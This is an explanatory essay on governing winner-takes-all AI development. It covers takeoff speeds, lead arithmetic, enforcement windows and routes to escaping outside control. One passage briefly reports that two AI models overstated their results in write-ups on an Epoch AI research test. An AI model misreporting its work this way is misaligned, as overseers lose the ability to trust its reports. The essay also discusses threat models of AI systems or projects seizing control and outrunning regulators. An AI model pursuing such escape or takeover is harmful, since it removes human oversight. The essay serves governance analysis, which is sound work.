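# Governing winner-takes-all AI development across fast, medium and slow takeoff speeds

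## What winner-takes-all AI development means and when a constraint binds

Winner-takes-all AI development is the possibility that one AI project gets so far ahead that the others cannot catch up, and that its owners, or the AI itself, gain lasting power over everyone else. Economists use "winner takes all" for markets in which the leading seller takes nearly all the sales. In writing about AI, the term refers to more than market dominance. A firm that dominates a market still has to pay taxes and obey court rulings, but a project that won in this stronger sense could refuse to do either.

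The leading project is the company, state programme or joint venture with the most capable AI. It may not release its best systems, so outsiders can be wrong about who leads. Its lead is the calendar time the second project needs to reach the leader's present capability. Being ahead in a technology usually has little consequence. AI might differ because a lead of a few months could widen into a very large gap in ability, and that gap could give the leader power.

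### From a lead to a winner

The argument that the gap will widen starts with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the loop with a programming assistant that does 1% of the work of building the next AI, which then arrives slightly sooner. A better assistant might do 5% or 50% of the work, and an AI that could do anything humans do would do all of it, quickly and in millions of copies.

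The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea a formula in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, the researcher Katja Grace's summary of the book's fourth chapter, states it as

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence}=\frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply most of the effort. After a point Bostrom calls crossover, the AI supplies most of it, so each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next. Growth accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as fast. If growth accelerates, a project that reaches crossover four months before its rivals improves quickly during those months while they are still improving slowly.

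Grace did not find Bostrom's argument convincing. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% quicker to use. If its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, the company saves 0.05% of its time, and its next improvements come 1.0005 times as fast. For the feedback loop to dominate, a project has to contribute more to its own progress than the rest of the world does, and Grace thought the argument was too qualitative to show that any project would.

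METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in autumn 2026 that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), according to *Quickly, There's No Time*. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 essay, compares this with the doubts of the writer Ramez Naam, who argued in September that AI automates only short stretches of research and that diminishing returns will cancel out the gains. Naam also saw no sign yet of faster progress, which METR's figures contradict, at least for Anthropic. The figures don't rule out his argument about diminishing returns, because a doubling of speed is a real feedback effect that could still level off.

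The idea that ability leads to power is older than the formula. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) wrote that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to stop others from catching up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* of *Situational Awareness* that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much as the American-led coalition's technology did in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. The war shows that a fairly ordinary gap in sensors and munitions can produce a rout. But the coalition had already fielded its weapons and faced a country with no nuclear deterrent, and a lead in AI research falls some way short of that position.

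### How fast is a takeoff?

The value of a given lead depends on how long the takeoff lasts. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond human in almost every field. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, use nearly this definition. Bostrom, quoted in a note by Kokotajlo for the research group AI Impacts, distinguished fast takeoffs lasting minutes to days, moderate ones lasting months or years, and slow ones lasting decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one.

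The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about the shape of takeoff, arguing in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that somebody will build a slightly worse version of any powerful AI before anybody builds the powerful one, and that the slightly worse version will already have transformed the world. This suggested defining takeoff speed by economic growth. As Kokotajlo reports the definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling, and so on.

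Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast by recent standards. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has grown in living memory. Kokotajlo checked the definition against estimates of world output since prehistory and found only two apparent cases of a takeoff faster than "slow". Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. Something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, though the records are sparse.

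Measuring takeoff speed by economic output can mislead anyone deciding when to act. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually for years while it remains a small part of the economy, and move total output only when it is close to transformative. By Christiano's definition that would be a fast takeoff, even though the technology developed slowly. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* therefore separates how quickly AI's capabilities improve from how quickly its impact on the world grows. A government that waits for growth statistics before acting might be tracking AI's impact when it needs to track its capabilities.

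Usage has since drifted further. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the use of "slow" to mean smooth. A smooth takeoff may well be over sooner in calendar time than an abrupt one, because AI has been speeding up AI research all along. One commenter said that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another, so a one-year takeoff would be slow by the second definition but not by the first.

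| Whose scale | Fast | Slow | A one-year takeoff is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, quoted by Kokotajlo | minutes to days | decades or centuries | moderate |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | days, weeks or months | years or decades | on the border |
| Christiano | output doubles in one year with no four-year doubling completed first | a four-year doubling comes first | either, depending on earlier growth |
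| The scale used below | days to weeks | decades | medium (months to a few years) |

Many recent writers would call that same year fast. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the scenarios most discussed in July 2026, in which AI goes from automating its own research to transforming the world in less than a year. Those are medium takeoffs on the scale in the table's last row. Forecasters increasingly avoid the word "fast" and name milestones instead. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an AI that can take over AI research at some point in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and its members give a 35–65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Christiano, too, now expects much faster gains within a year or two. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano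 and Wiblin, 2026), a set of lectures introduced by the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Christiano calls the risk that AI systems seize control within three years "high".

### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

Bostrom calls a lead large enough to decide the whole contest a "decisive strategic advantage". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition from *Superintelligence*: technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Advocates of an American race for AI tend to use milder language. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of "robust military superiority". This is a lower standard, because a country can be militarily superior to its rivals and still be unable to rule them.

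Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. Dominating the world may also be much harder than threatening to destroy it, so a project could do irreparable harm, or escape its regulators' control, well before it reached Bostrom's threshold.

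The usual historical test case is the American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), one reader thought that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities at once. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry, and would more likely have overrun the rest of Europe. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that much of what holds people back in such a position, including their dislike of risking everything on a 50–50 chance, need not hold back an artificial system.

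If the holder of a decisive advantage uses it, the result may be a singleton. Bostrom defined this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would all qualify. A singleton can also arise without a winner, for instance if every society converges on the same values or adopts one self-enforcing moral code. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, and saw advantages in one, such as the ability to end arms races, which rival powers may be unable to do.

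The danger of a singleton is that nothing outside it would correct its mistakes. A badly run state loses ground to its competitors, its people emigrate, and its neighbours invade or set a better example. None of that would happen under a bad singleton, and Bostrom added that with good enough surveillance a singleton might be stable forever. Anyone who wants a say in how a singleton behaves therefore has to secure it before the singleton forms.

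### A company has a state above it

Whether AI development should have a single winner was a matter of political debate in autumn 2026. At a White House event in late September, where technology executives signed an accord on safeguards, President Donald Trump said of superintelligence that "you're probably not going to have a second place", according to the news agency IANS. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence, said it wanted many companies to succeed, and rejected a race with one company as "sole winner".

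The statements conflict less than they seem to, because Trump was talking about rivalry with China and OpenAI was talking mainly about companies. Someone could consistently want a single country to win and a dozen AI firms to thrive within it. A winning country and a winning company would also be accountable to different people.

A leading company is subject to a state's law. Courts can enforce its contracts, and if it defies them, the state can send police to its offices or cut the power to its data centres. In the 2014 discussion of Bostrom's book, Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start stealing the world's resources without being punished. By Christiano's rough estimate, a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 1,000 times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries,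 and at 10,000 times it would command only a modest fraction of world output. Christiano acknowledged that a very fast and surprising jump in capability could change the calculation.

A leading state has no such authority over it. It controls its own courts and police, and foreign governments can only bargain with it, withhold things it needs or threaten it. It also starts from a much stronger position than a company. Grace remarked that the United States of 1945 was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group with the same bomb would have found domination far harder. A company can become similarly free of outside enforcement if its government nationalises it or comes to depend on it so heavily that officials stop enforcing the law against it. The same rules would still formally apply, but nobody independent would be left to enforce them.

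### When a constraint binds

A constraint is a rule, dependence or agreement that makes the leading project act against its own preference. A safety rule that the project would follow anyway is not a constraint. A contract, a statute, a need for imported chips or a treaty might be one, but each binds only if someone can detect a breach, still has the means to act on it, and can respond before the leading project is out of reach.

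The last condition compares two lengths of time. The response time $R$ is what the enforcer needs to detect the breach, decide what to do and carry it out. The window $W$ runs from the first detectable breach to the moment the project can ignore those who would enforce the rule:

$$R = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < W$$

An enforcer that cannot reach a decision has an infinite response time, however good its inspectors are. Meeting the test does not guarantee success, because a government may act in time but act badly. A constraint can also bind without any enforcement if the project complies because it expects a timely response.

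The window closes at different times for different enforcers. An investor loses its influence once the project no longer needs money, perhaps years before a government loses the ability to switch off a data centre. Christiano's lectures describe the end point for governments, when a president trying to stop the AI systems would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The LessWrong commenter who objected to "slow" preferred to measure something close to this window, from when senior officials realise what is coming until the first AI systems that could take over the world.

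Three invented cases show how much the speed of takeoff matters. In each, the leader has a constant four-month lead. The enforcer needs 90 days: 30 to detect a breach, 45 to decide and 15 to act. The breach becomes detectable on the first day of the takeoff, and the enforcer can still constrain the leader until the last day. None of these figures is a forecast.

| Illustrative takeoff | The leader's position when the second project begins its own takeoff | Window | A 90-day response comes |
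|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks (fast) | finished about 15 weeks ago | 14 days | too late |
| One year (medium) | a third of the way through, by the calendar | 365 days | in time |
| Twenty years (slow) | one sixtieth of the way through | about 7,300 days | in time |

The four-month lead matters most when the enforcer is a rival project. In the two-week takeoff, the second project has not yet reached human-level AI when the leader finishes, so it can't enforce a promise between the two developers. In the twenty-year takeoff, the two projects have nearly equal capabilities throughout.

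Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the results. If the leader in the one-year case hides its breach for ten months, only about 60 days remain, and the 90-day response fails. In the two-week case, suppose the rule covers preparations, such as assembling the computing power for a very large training run, and a breach is visible 100 days before takeoff begins. The window is then 114 days, so the 90-day response succeeds with 24 days to spare. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues similarly that agreements to share power after advanced AI arrives are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion starts.

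*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes Christiano's worry that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough "to notice when things are starting to go off the rails", or to respond appropriately. If he is right, detection could use up much of the time available to respond before anyone starts deciding what to do.

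## Estimating how far ahead the leading project would get

A four-month lead can be decisive in a fast takeoff but matter little in a slow one. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the length of the lead with the length of the takeoff in general terms. He expected a single front-runner in a fast takeoff and several projects close together in a slow one, and thought either outcome was possible in a takeoff lasting months or a few years.

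### From months to multiples

Some arithmetic makes the comparison more exact. Suppose that capability doubles ten times during takeoff, at even intervals, which multiplies it by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Suppose also that the second project follows exactly the same path as the leader, but later. If takeoff lasts $T$ months and the lead is $L$ months, then while both projects are in takeoff the leader is ahead by a factor of

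$$G = 2^{10L/T}$$

If the lead is longer than the takeoff, the leader finishes before the second project starts, and the factor reaches its maximum of 1,024. The results for the three invented cases, with a four-month lead, are as follows.

| Illustrative takeoff | Time per doubling | Doublings in four months | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks (fast) | 1.4 days | all ten | about 1,000 times |
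| One year (medium) | 5 weeks | 3.3 | about 10 times |
| Twenty years (slow) | 2 years | 0.17 | about 1.12 times |

In the one-year case, the gap grows to about tenfold during the leader's first four months, before the second project's takeoff begins, and then stays there until the leader finishes.

The formula also gives the lead needed to produce a given gap. For a hundredfold gap, the leader needs a lead of about two-thirds of the takeoff, which is nine days in the fast case, eight months in the medium one and thirteen years in the slow one. Thirteen years is a very long time to keep a technology from a determined rival, given that the Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb.

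These multiples assume ten doublings, which is an arbitrary number. With twenty, the gap would be about 100-fold in a one-year takeoff, though still only 1.26-fold in a twenty-year one. It is also unclear what doubles. If it is the number of AI researchers that a given stock of chips can run, a project with a tenfold lead would in effect have ten times the staff, but it might not make ten times as many discoveries.

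On the blog Planned Obsolescence, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra suggests measuring takeoff by physical technology instead. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries and robotics will make in one calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. If the number is in the hundreds, a six-month lead in AI could become a lead of centuries in weapons. Cotra suspects that most people who are relaxed about AI expect only somewhat quicker research, with no takeoff. On their view, the gap stays close to 1 however long the lead is.

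The calculation also assumes that the lead stays the same length and that the doublings come at even intervals. Both assumptions are doubtful.

### How long the leads are now

Four months matches one estimate of a real lead. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, puts Chinese models about four months behind American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The forecasters suspected that the true gap was longer, because a four-month gap would have meant that China already had a match for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and they doubted that it did. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports Amodei's argument that the American lead is big enough that the country can take reasonable precautions.

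American developers are closer to one another. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index in late October 2026. Three weeks later, it ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI above Google's next release. This suggests leads of weeks, at least among models that outsiders can test.

The leader's best model may be unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's autumn study of Anthropic covered three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. Counting these models rules out the argument that the pace of progress had not changed apart from a single jump at Mythos. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public releases could still make that argument.

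Small errors in measuring the lead matter in a medium takeoff. If the leader holds back its best model for three months while its rival releases everything immediately, a four-month lead looks like one month. In the one-year case, observers would then infer a 1.8-fold gap when the real gap was tenfold.

### Whether leads grow or shrink

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could win even if, as Christiano expected, AI progress resembles the Industrial Revolution run 10 to 100 times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took about two centuries, the faster version would take two to twenty years.

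Kokotajlo estimated from military history that, at several points in the last 300 years, the strongest nation could have conquered the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. A single ship of a new type could often defeat a whole fleet of the type it replaced. So a nation 30 years ahead of its contemporaries could have conquered them too. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead falls to between 0.3 and 3 years. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over at 30% or more.

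By this conversion, a four-month lead is worth between 3 and 33 years of industrial-era progress, so it reaches 30 years only if progress is at least 90 times as fast. In Kokotajlo's own scenario, a one-year lead narrows to six months, which the essay equates with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At the stated speeds, six months is worth 5 to 50 years, and much of that range is also below 30.

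Critics had objected that to get so far ahead, a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied with a simple model in which each project either publishes its innovations or hoards them as secrets, and can use its own secrets plus everything public. The project with the most secrets is therefore ahead, even if all the others together innovate much faster. Its advantage grows as long as it adds to its secrets faster than any other project. Kokotajlo thought a project could keep this up for about five years, because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which won't become 100 times faster just because research does, and because DeepMind's parent company had already tolerated years of losses.

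Anthropic's behaviour in November 2026 fits the model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from METR's public report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as writing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

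Kokotajlo later found that the essay had made a serious mistake by measuring leads in secrets instead of time. Suppose the leader has 40 secrets its rival lacks, and the rival makes ten innovations a month. The leader is then four months ahead. If research speeds up tenfold everywhere and the leader still has only 40 secrets, the rival catches up in 12 days. The leader would need 400 secrets to stay four months ahead.

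A leader can keep a constant lead in time if its progress comes mainly from its own work. Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. They stay three seconds apart as they accelerate, while the distance between them grows. But if nine-tenths of the acceleration comes from a wind blowing on both cars, which represents public research, the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. The constant four-month lead in the three cases therefore describes a leader that relies on its own discoveries. After the correction, Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage. He also accepted that power might depend on the number of secrets, in which case a shorter lead in time would matter less.

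In response to the essay, Christiano argued that a project refusing to sell its technology should fall behind projects that sell, because payments from customers fund more research. Kokotajlo answered that investors can support a project for years, but acknowledged that very fast growth weakens this answer, because the backers who can afford the leading project one year may be relatively poor three years later. Christiano agreed that a major state could get far enough ahead to win a war. He doubted that a company could, because a project with more computing power than all its rivals combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending.

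Selling and hoarding are more compatible than this exchange implies. Another commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out that a company can sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, much as Google does with its search engine. Leading AI companies now do this. A state can also tax the booming economy to fund a secret project, as Kokotajlo noted.

The economist Robin Hanson has made the more general case for diffusion, including in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argues that progress usually comes from many small improvements by different teams, so a team that borrows and buys from the others will beat one that works alone. It is unclear whether AI fits this pattern. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most software progress, and that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes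 that help mainly in very large training runs. A single project could more easily find a handful of big ideas than thousands of small ones, but a spy could also more easily steal them.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that if an American company soon trains an AI that can take over AI research, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and might get the trained model too. England's laws to keep its early industrial technology at home failed in a similar way, because entrepreneurs and spies got blueprints past customs officials. In the one-year case, if the second project steals the leader's model halfway through the year and needs a month to put it to use, the lead falls from four months to one, and the gap from 10 times to 1.8 times. In the two-week case, the thief would have to do all this within days. Readers of Kokotajlo's essay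 disagreed about how quickly a thief could put stolen code to use. One doubted that a thief could learn to use it as skilfully as its makers in only a few months, while another expected the learning to speed up along with everything else.

A rival can imitate the leader without stealing anything. If it can query the leader's product, it can train its own model on the answers. If a developer releases its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, everyone else can start from that model. But a leader that wants to keep its lead won't release its weights, and an open model from the fourth-place project helps the second-place project only if it is better than what the second-place project already has.

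Rivals might also pool their research. Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would struggle because it would have to keep its discoveries secret from the leader, and each additional member could leak them.

### Models of a software-driven explosion

Several economic models drop the assumption of evenly spaced doublings. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, which could then improve the software further. Progress keeps accelerating if this feedback loop outpaces diminishing returns, a scenario they call a software intelligence explosion, and slows if it doesn't.

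The example starts with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and each later doubling is quicker. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and the doublings get slower. If it takes four, the pace stays constant. Taken literally, the accelerating version reaches infinite capability after eight months, but in reality physical limits would stop it at some unknown point.

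The key parameter is the returns to research, $r$, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of software needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows if $r$ is below 1.

Estimates of $r$ are based on data from when people did the research. Eth and Davidson rely mostly on Epoch AI's analyses, which compare growth in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. The central estimate for computer vision is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for four other areas range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Most of these numbers are above 1, but the range for computer vision extends below 1, and the number of researchers is a crude measure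 of effort.

The value of $r$ also changes how far ahead a four-month lead puts a project. The next table keeps the one-year takeoff and the ten doublings but spaces the doublings according to $r$, again for illustration only.

| $r$ | Each doubling takes | Gap in month 4, when the rival starts | Gap in month 12, when the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer than the last | about 97 times | about 2.5 times |
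| 1 | as long as the last | about 10 times | about 10 times |
| 1.4 | 18% less time than the last | about 3 times | about 50 times |

With slowing returns, the leader is furthest ahead early, and the rival then narrows the gap. With accelerating returns, the gap looks modest for months and becomes very large near the end. A regulator who measured the gap in month four and assumed it would stay the same would be badly wrong in both cases.

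Eth and Davidson name two obstacles to an explosion: a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run, and training a new model can take months. They think better algorithms could shorten both the experiments and the training. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested the first obstacle with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They used a standard function that combines computing power for research, $K$, with research labour, $Q$:

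$$F=\left[\alpha K^{\rho}+(1-\alpha)Q^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips if $\rho$ is positive, but if $\rho$ is negative, the supply of chips caps output. For example, with $\alpha = 1/2$, $\rho = -1$ and one unit of each input, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would only double output. In one of Whitfill and Wu's two specifications, labour substitutes easily for computing power, while in the other, computing power is a binding limit. The historical data don't yet show whether to expect an explosion or a ceiling.

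*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes a more sceptical case. If computing power contributes about two-thirds of research output and labour one-third, extra AI researchers add only a third as much as the simple model assumes. In that case $r$ would have to exceed 3 before progress accelerated, and most of Epoch's estimates are well below that. The post proposes giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets to test how much computing power matters.

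In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed that an explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. A four-month lead would equal a year of progress at the old rate if three years were compressed into one, and more than three years of progress if ten were. The probabilities depend on how far software can improve before it reaches physical limits, which they estimated by interviewing people about possible gains. When critics objected that their range for this limit was too narrow, Davidson agreed that it was fair to widen it and to put more probability on dramatic explosions.

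### How much AI research AI does now

Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends partly on the definition. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a commentary on a paper by nine economists, attributes much of the confusion to conflicting definitions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy. Anthropic does not claim to have such an AI, but AI already does a growing part of the research.

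In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its AI model, Claude, had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Infobae reports, however, that staff told METR researchers that AI mainly assists with the work, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

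METR reported a doubling in the pace of progress, which is visible in Anthropic's benchmark scores. According to The Indian Express, those scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real improvement.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. If the employees were even roughly right, though, a twelvefold gain for individuals had produced only a twofold gain for the company, as one would expect if experiments and chips were holding the research back. METR saw no major bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

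In October 2026, Epoch AI gave models a harder test, to see whether they could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. The test doesn't contradict Anthropic's 26%, because most research work doesn't involve inventing a new method. But it suggests that the best ideas still came from people in autumn 2026, whereas an explosion in Eth and Davidson's sense requires AI to do every task.

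The effect of the doubled pace on Anthropic's lead depends on its rivals, which METR did not study. If a company starts four months ahead and then works twice as fast as its rival for a year, it ends the year 16 months ahead, measured at the rival's pace. If both companies double their speed at once, the rival trails by only two months, because it covers the original gap twice as fast.

### How long forecasters expect takeoff to last

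METR's findings sharply changed the forecasts. Three months earlier, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as METR's figures imply. Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to predict when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Simple extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to histories that match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. The date was later when they also required slower progress in May 2026. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

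An early start does not imply a short takeoff. In August the AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of the chance of a very fast takeoff after adding the time developers need to retrain a model before they can benefit from better software. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, gave a 25% chance that unknown delays would put at least six months between AI that can replace a company's programmers and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. He also thought that automating chip research would make a gap of more than five years quite unlikely. This interval overlaps with takeoff but ends before AI is far beyond human ability, though six months and five years are still useful limits to try in the formula. With ten evenly spaced doublings, a four-month lead amounts to a factor of about 100 in a six-month takeoff and only 1.6 in a five-year one, even though both takeoffs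 count as medium.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the forecasts rest on benchmarks that are much tidier than real work. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts had predicted. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company had not released figures of the same quality, while METR had measured the acceleration only at Anthropic. The two sets of figures measure different things, but if both are right, one developer may be speeding up while its rivals are not.

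## Judging whether the lead would put the project beyond outside control

To escape a rule, the leading project has to defeat whoever would enforce it, and some enforcers are much easier to defeat than others. Being a thousand times better at research does not in itself stop the police from entering a building. In discussing concentrated power, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment needs to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

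### Three thresholds

People who talk about "winning" the AI race often fail to distinguish three thresholds. A project crosses the first when no other developer can catch up with it or punish it for breaking a promise. It crosses the second when its own country's courts, ministers and police can no longer make it comply. It crosses the third, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, when no state or coalition can stop it from dominating the world.

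World domination is by far the hardest of these. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. The same wars show that a weak party can be very hard to govern, but those opponents had territory and many fighters. An AI company has neither, so it would need another way to make enforcement fail.

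### Military superiority

A state that controls the leading project could turn its lead into weapons, but some of its rivals have nuclear weapons. Nikita Lalwani, interviewed on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, calls the secure second strike the cornerstone of deterrence. As long as a country can still do unacceptable damage after absorbing a nuclear attack, attacking it first would be suicidal. In a summary of the conversation, the interviewer, Rodriguez, describes one way around this, a "splendid first strike" that destroys the country's whole arsenal. The attacker would have to locate every submarine and mobile launcher. According to Lawfare, whether advanced AI breaks nuclear deterrence is a more important question than who builds it first.

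The lead might put the project beyond outside control by weakening other states' nuclear deterrents, according to *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026). To avoid retaliation, an attacker would have to prevent the victim from launching on warning, sink all its submarines within minutes, find its mobile launchers, hit its silos almost directly, and shoot down whatever survived. It would also have to overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks that cost is the main obstacle, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The attacker could then afford radar satellites that spot submarines' wakes, underwater drones that follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

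AI would have to cut costs a great deal to make missile defence cheaper than attack. In one of Pimpale's examples, a missile costs \$1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs \$10 million. Defence would be cheaper if the interceptor cost \$100,000, but that would take a hundredfold cut. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold cut, which would only make the two prices equal. Research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending at two launch companies that Pimpale examined. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. The rest of the saving would have to come from production, where Pimpale also expects parts to get much cheaper. For example, a device that satellites use for orientation can cost over \$100,000, although its components may cost a few thousand.

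All this hardware takes years to build and launch, and other countries can watch that happen. They can add silos and submarines, or try to slow the leader's AI work while the gap is still small. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* warns that rivals have kept their deterrents secure only because military technology advanced slowly, and that automated weapons research could leave them without enough time to adapt. This is a serious concern for a takeoff lasting a year or more. In a two-week takeoff, the leader would finish with excellent designs but no new satellites.

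### Faster economic growth

A country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone, if its economy outgrew all the others combined. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the fact that economies have been growing roughly exponentially, so that two countries growing at the same rate keep the same relative size. If AI could do all mental and physical work, a country could invest its output in more labour, which would produce more output, and growth would keep accelerating. Most economists do not expect this, as the essay acknowledges. It models the acceleration as

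$$Y(t)=\frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is the economy's starting size, $t$ is time and $k$ is a constant. An economy that follows this equation has a growth rate proportional to its size. Suppose the American economy starts out eight times as big as the British one. By the time it has doubled, the British economy has grown by only 7%, and the ratio is 15 to 1.

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as a bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the countries that produce the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought finds it plausible that AI would raise the American share above half, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would bring the American share to about 70%. That figure makes sense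 if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, since multiplying the 25% share itself by eight would give an impossible 200%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

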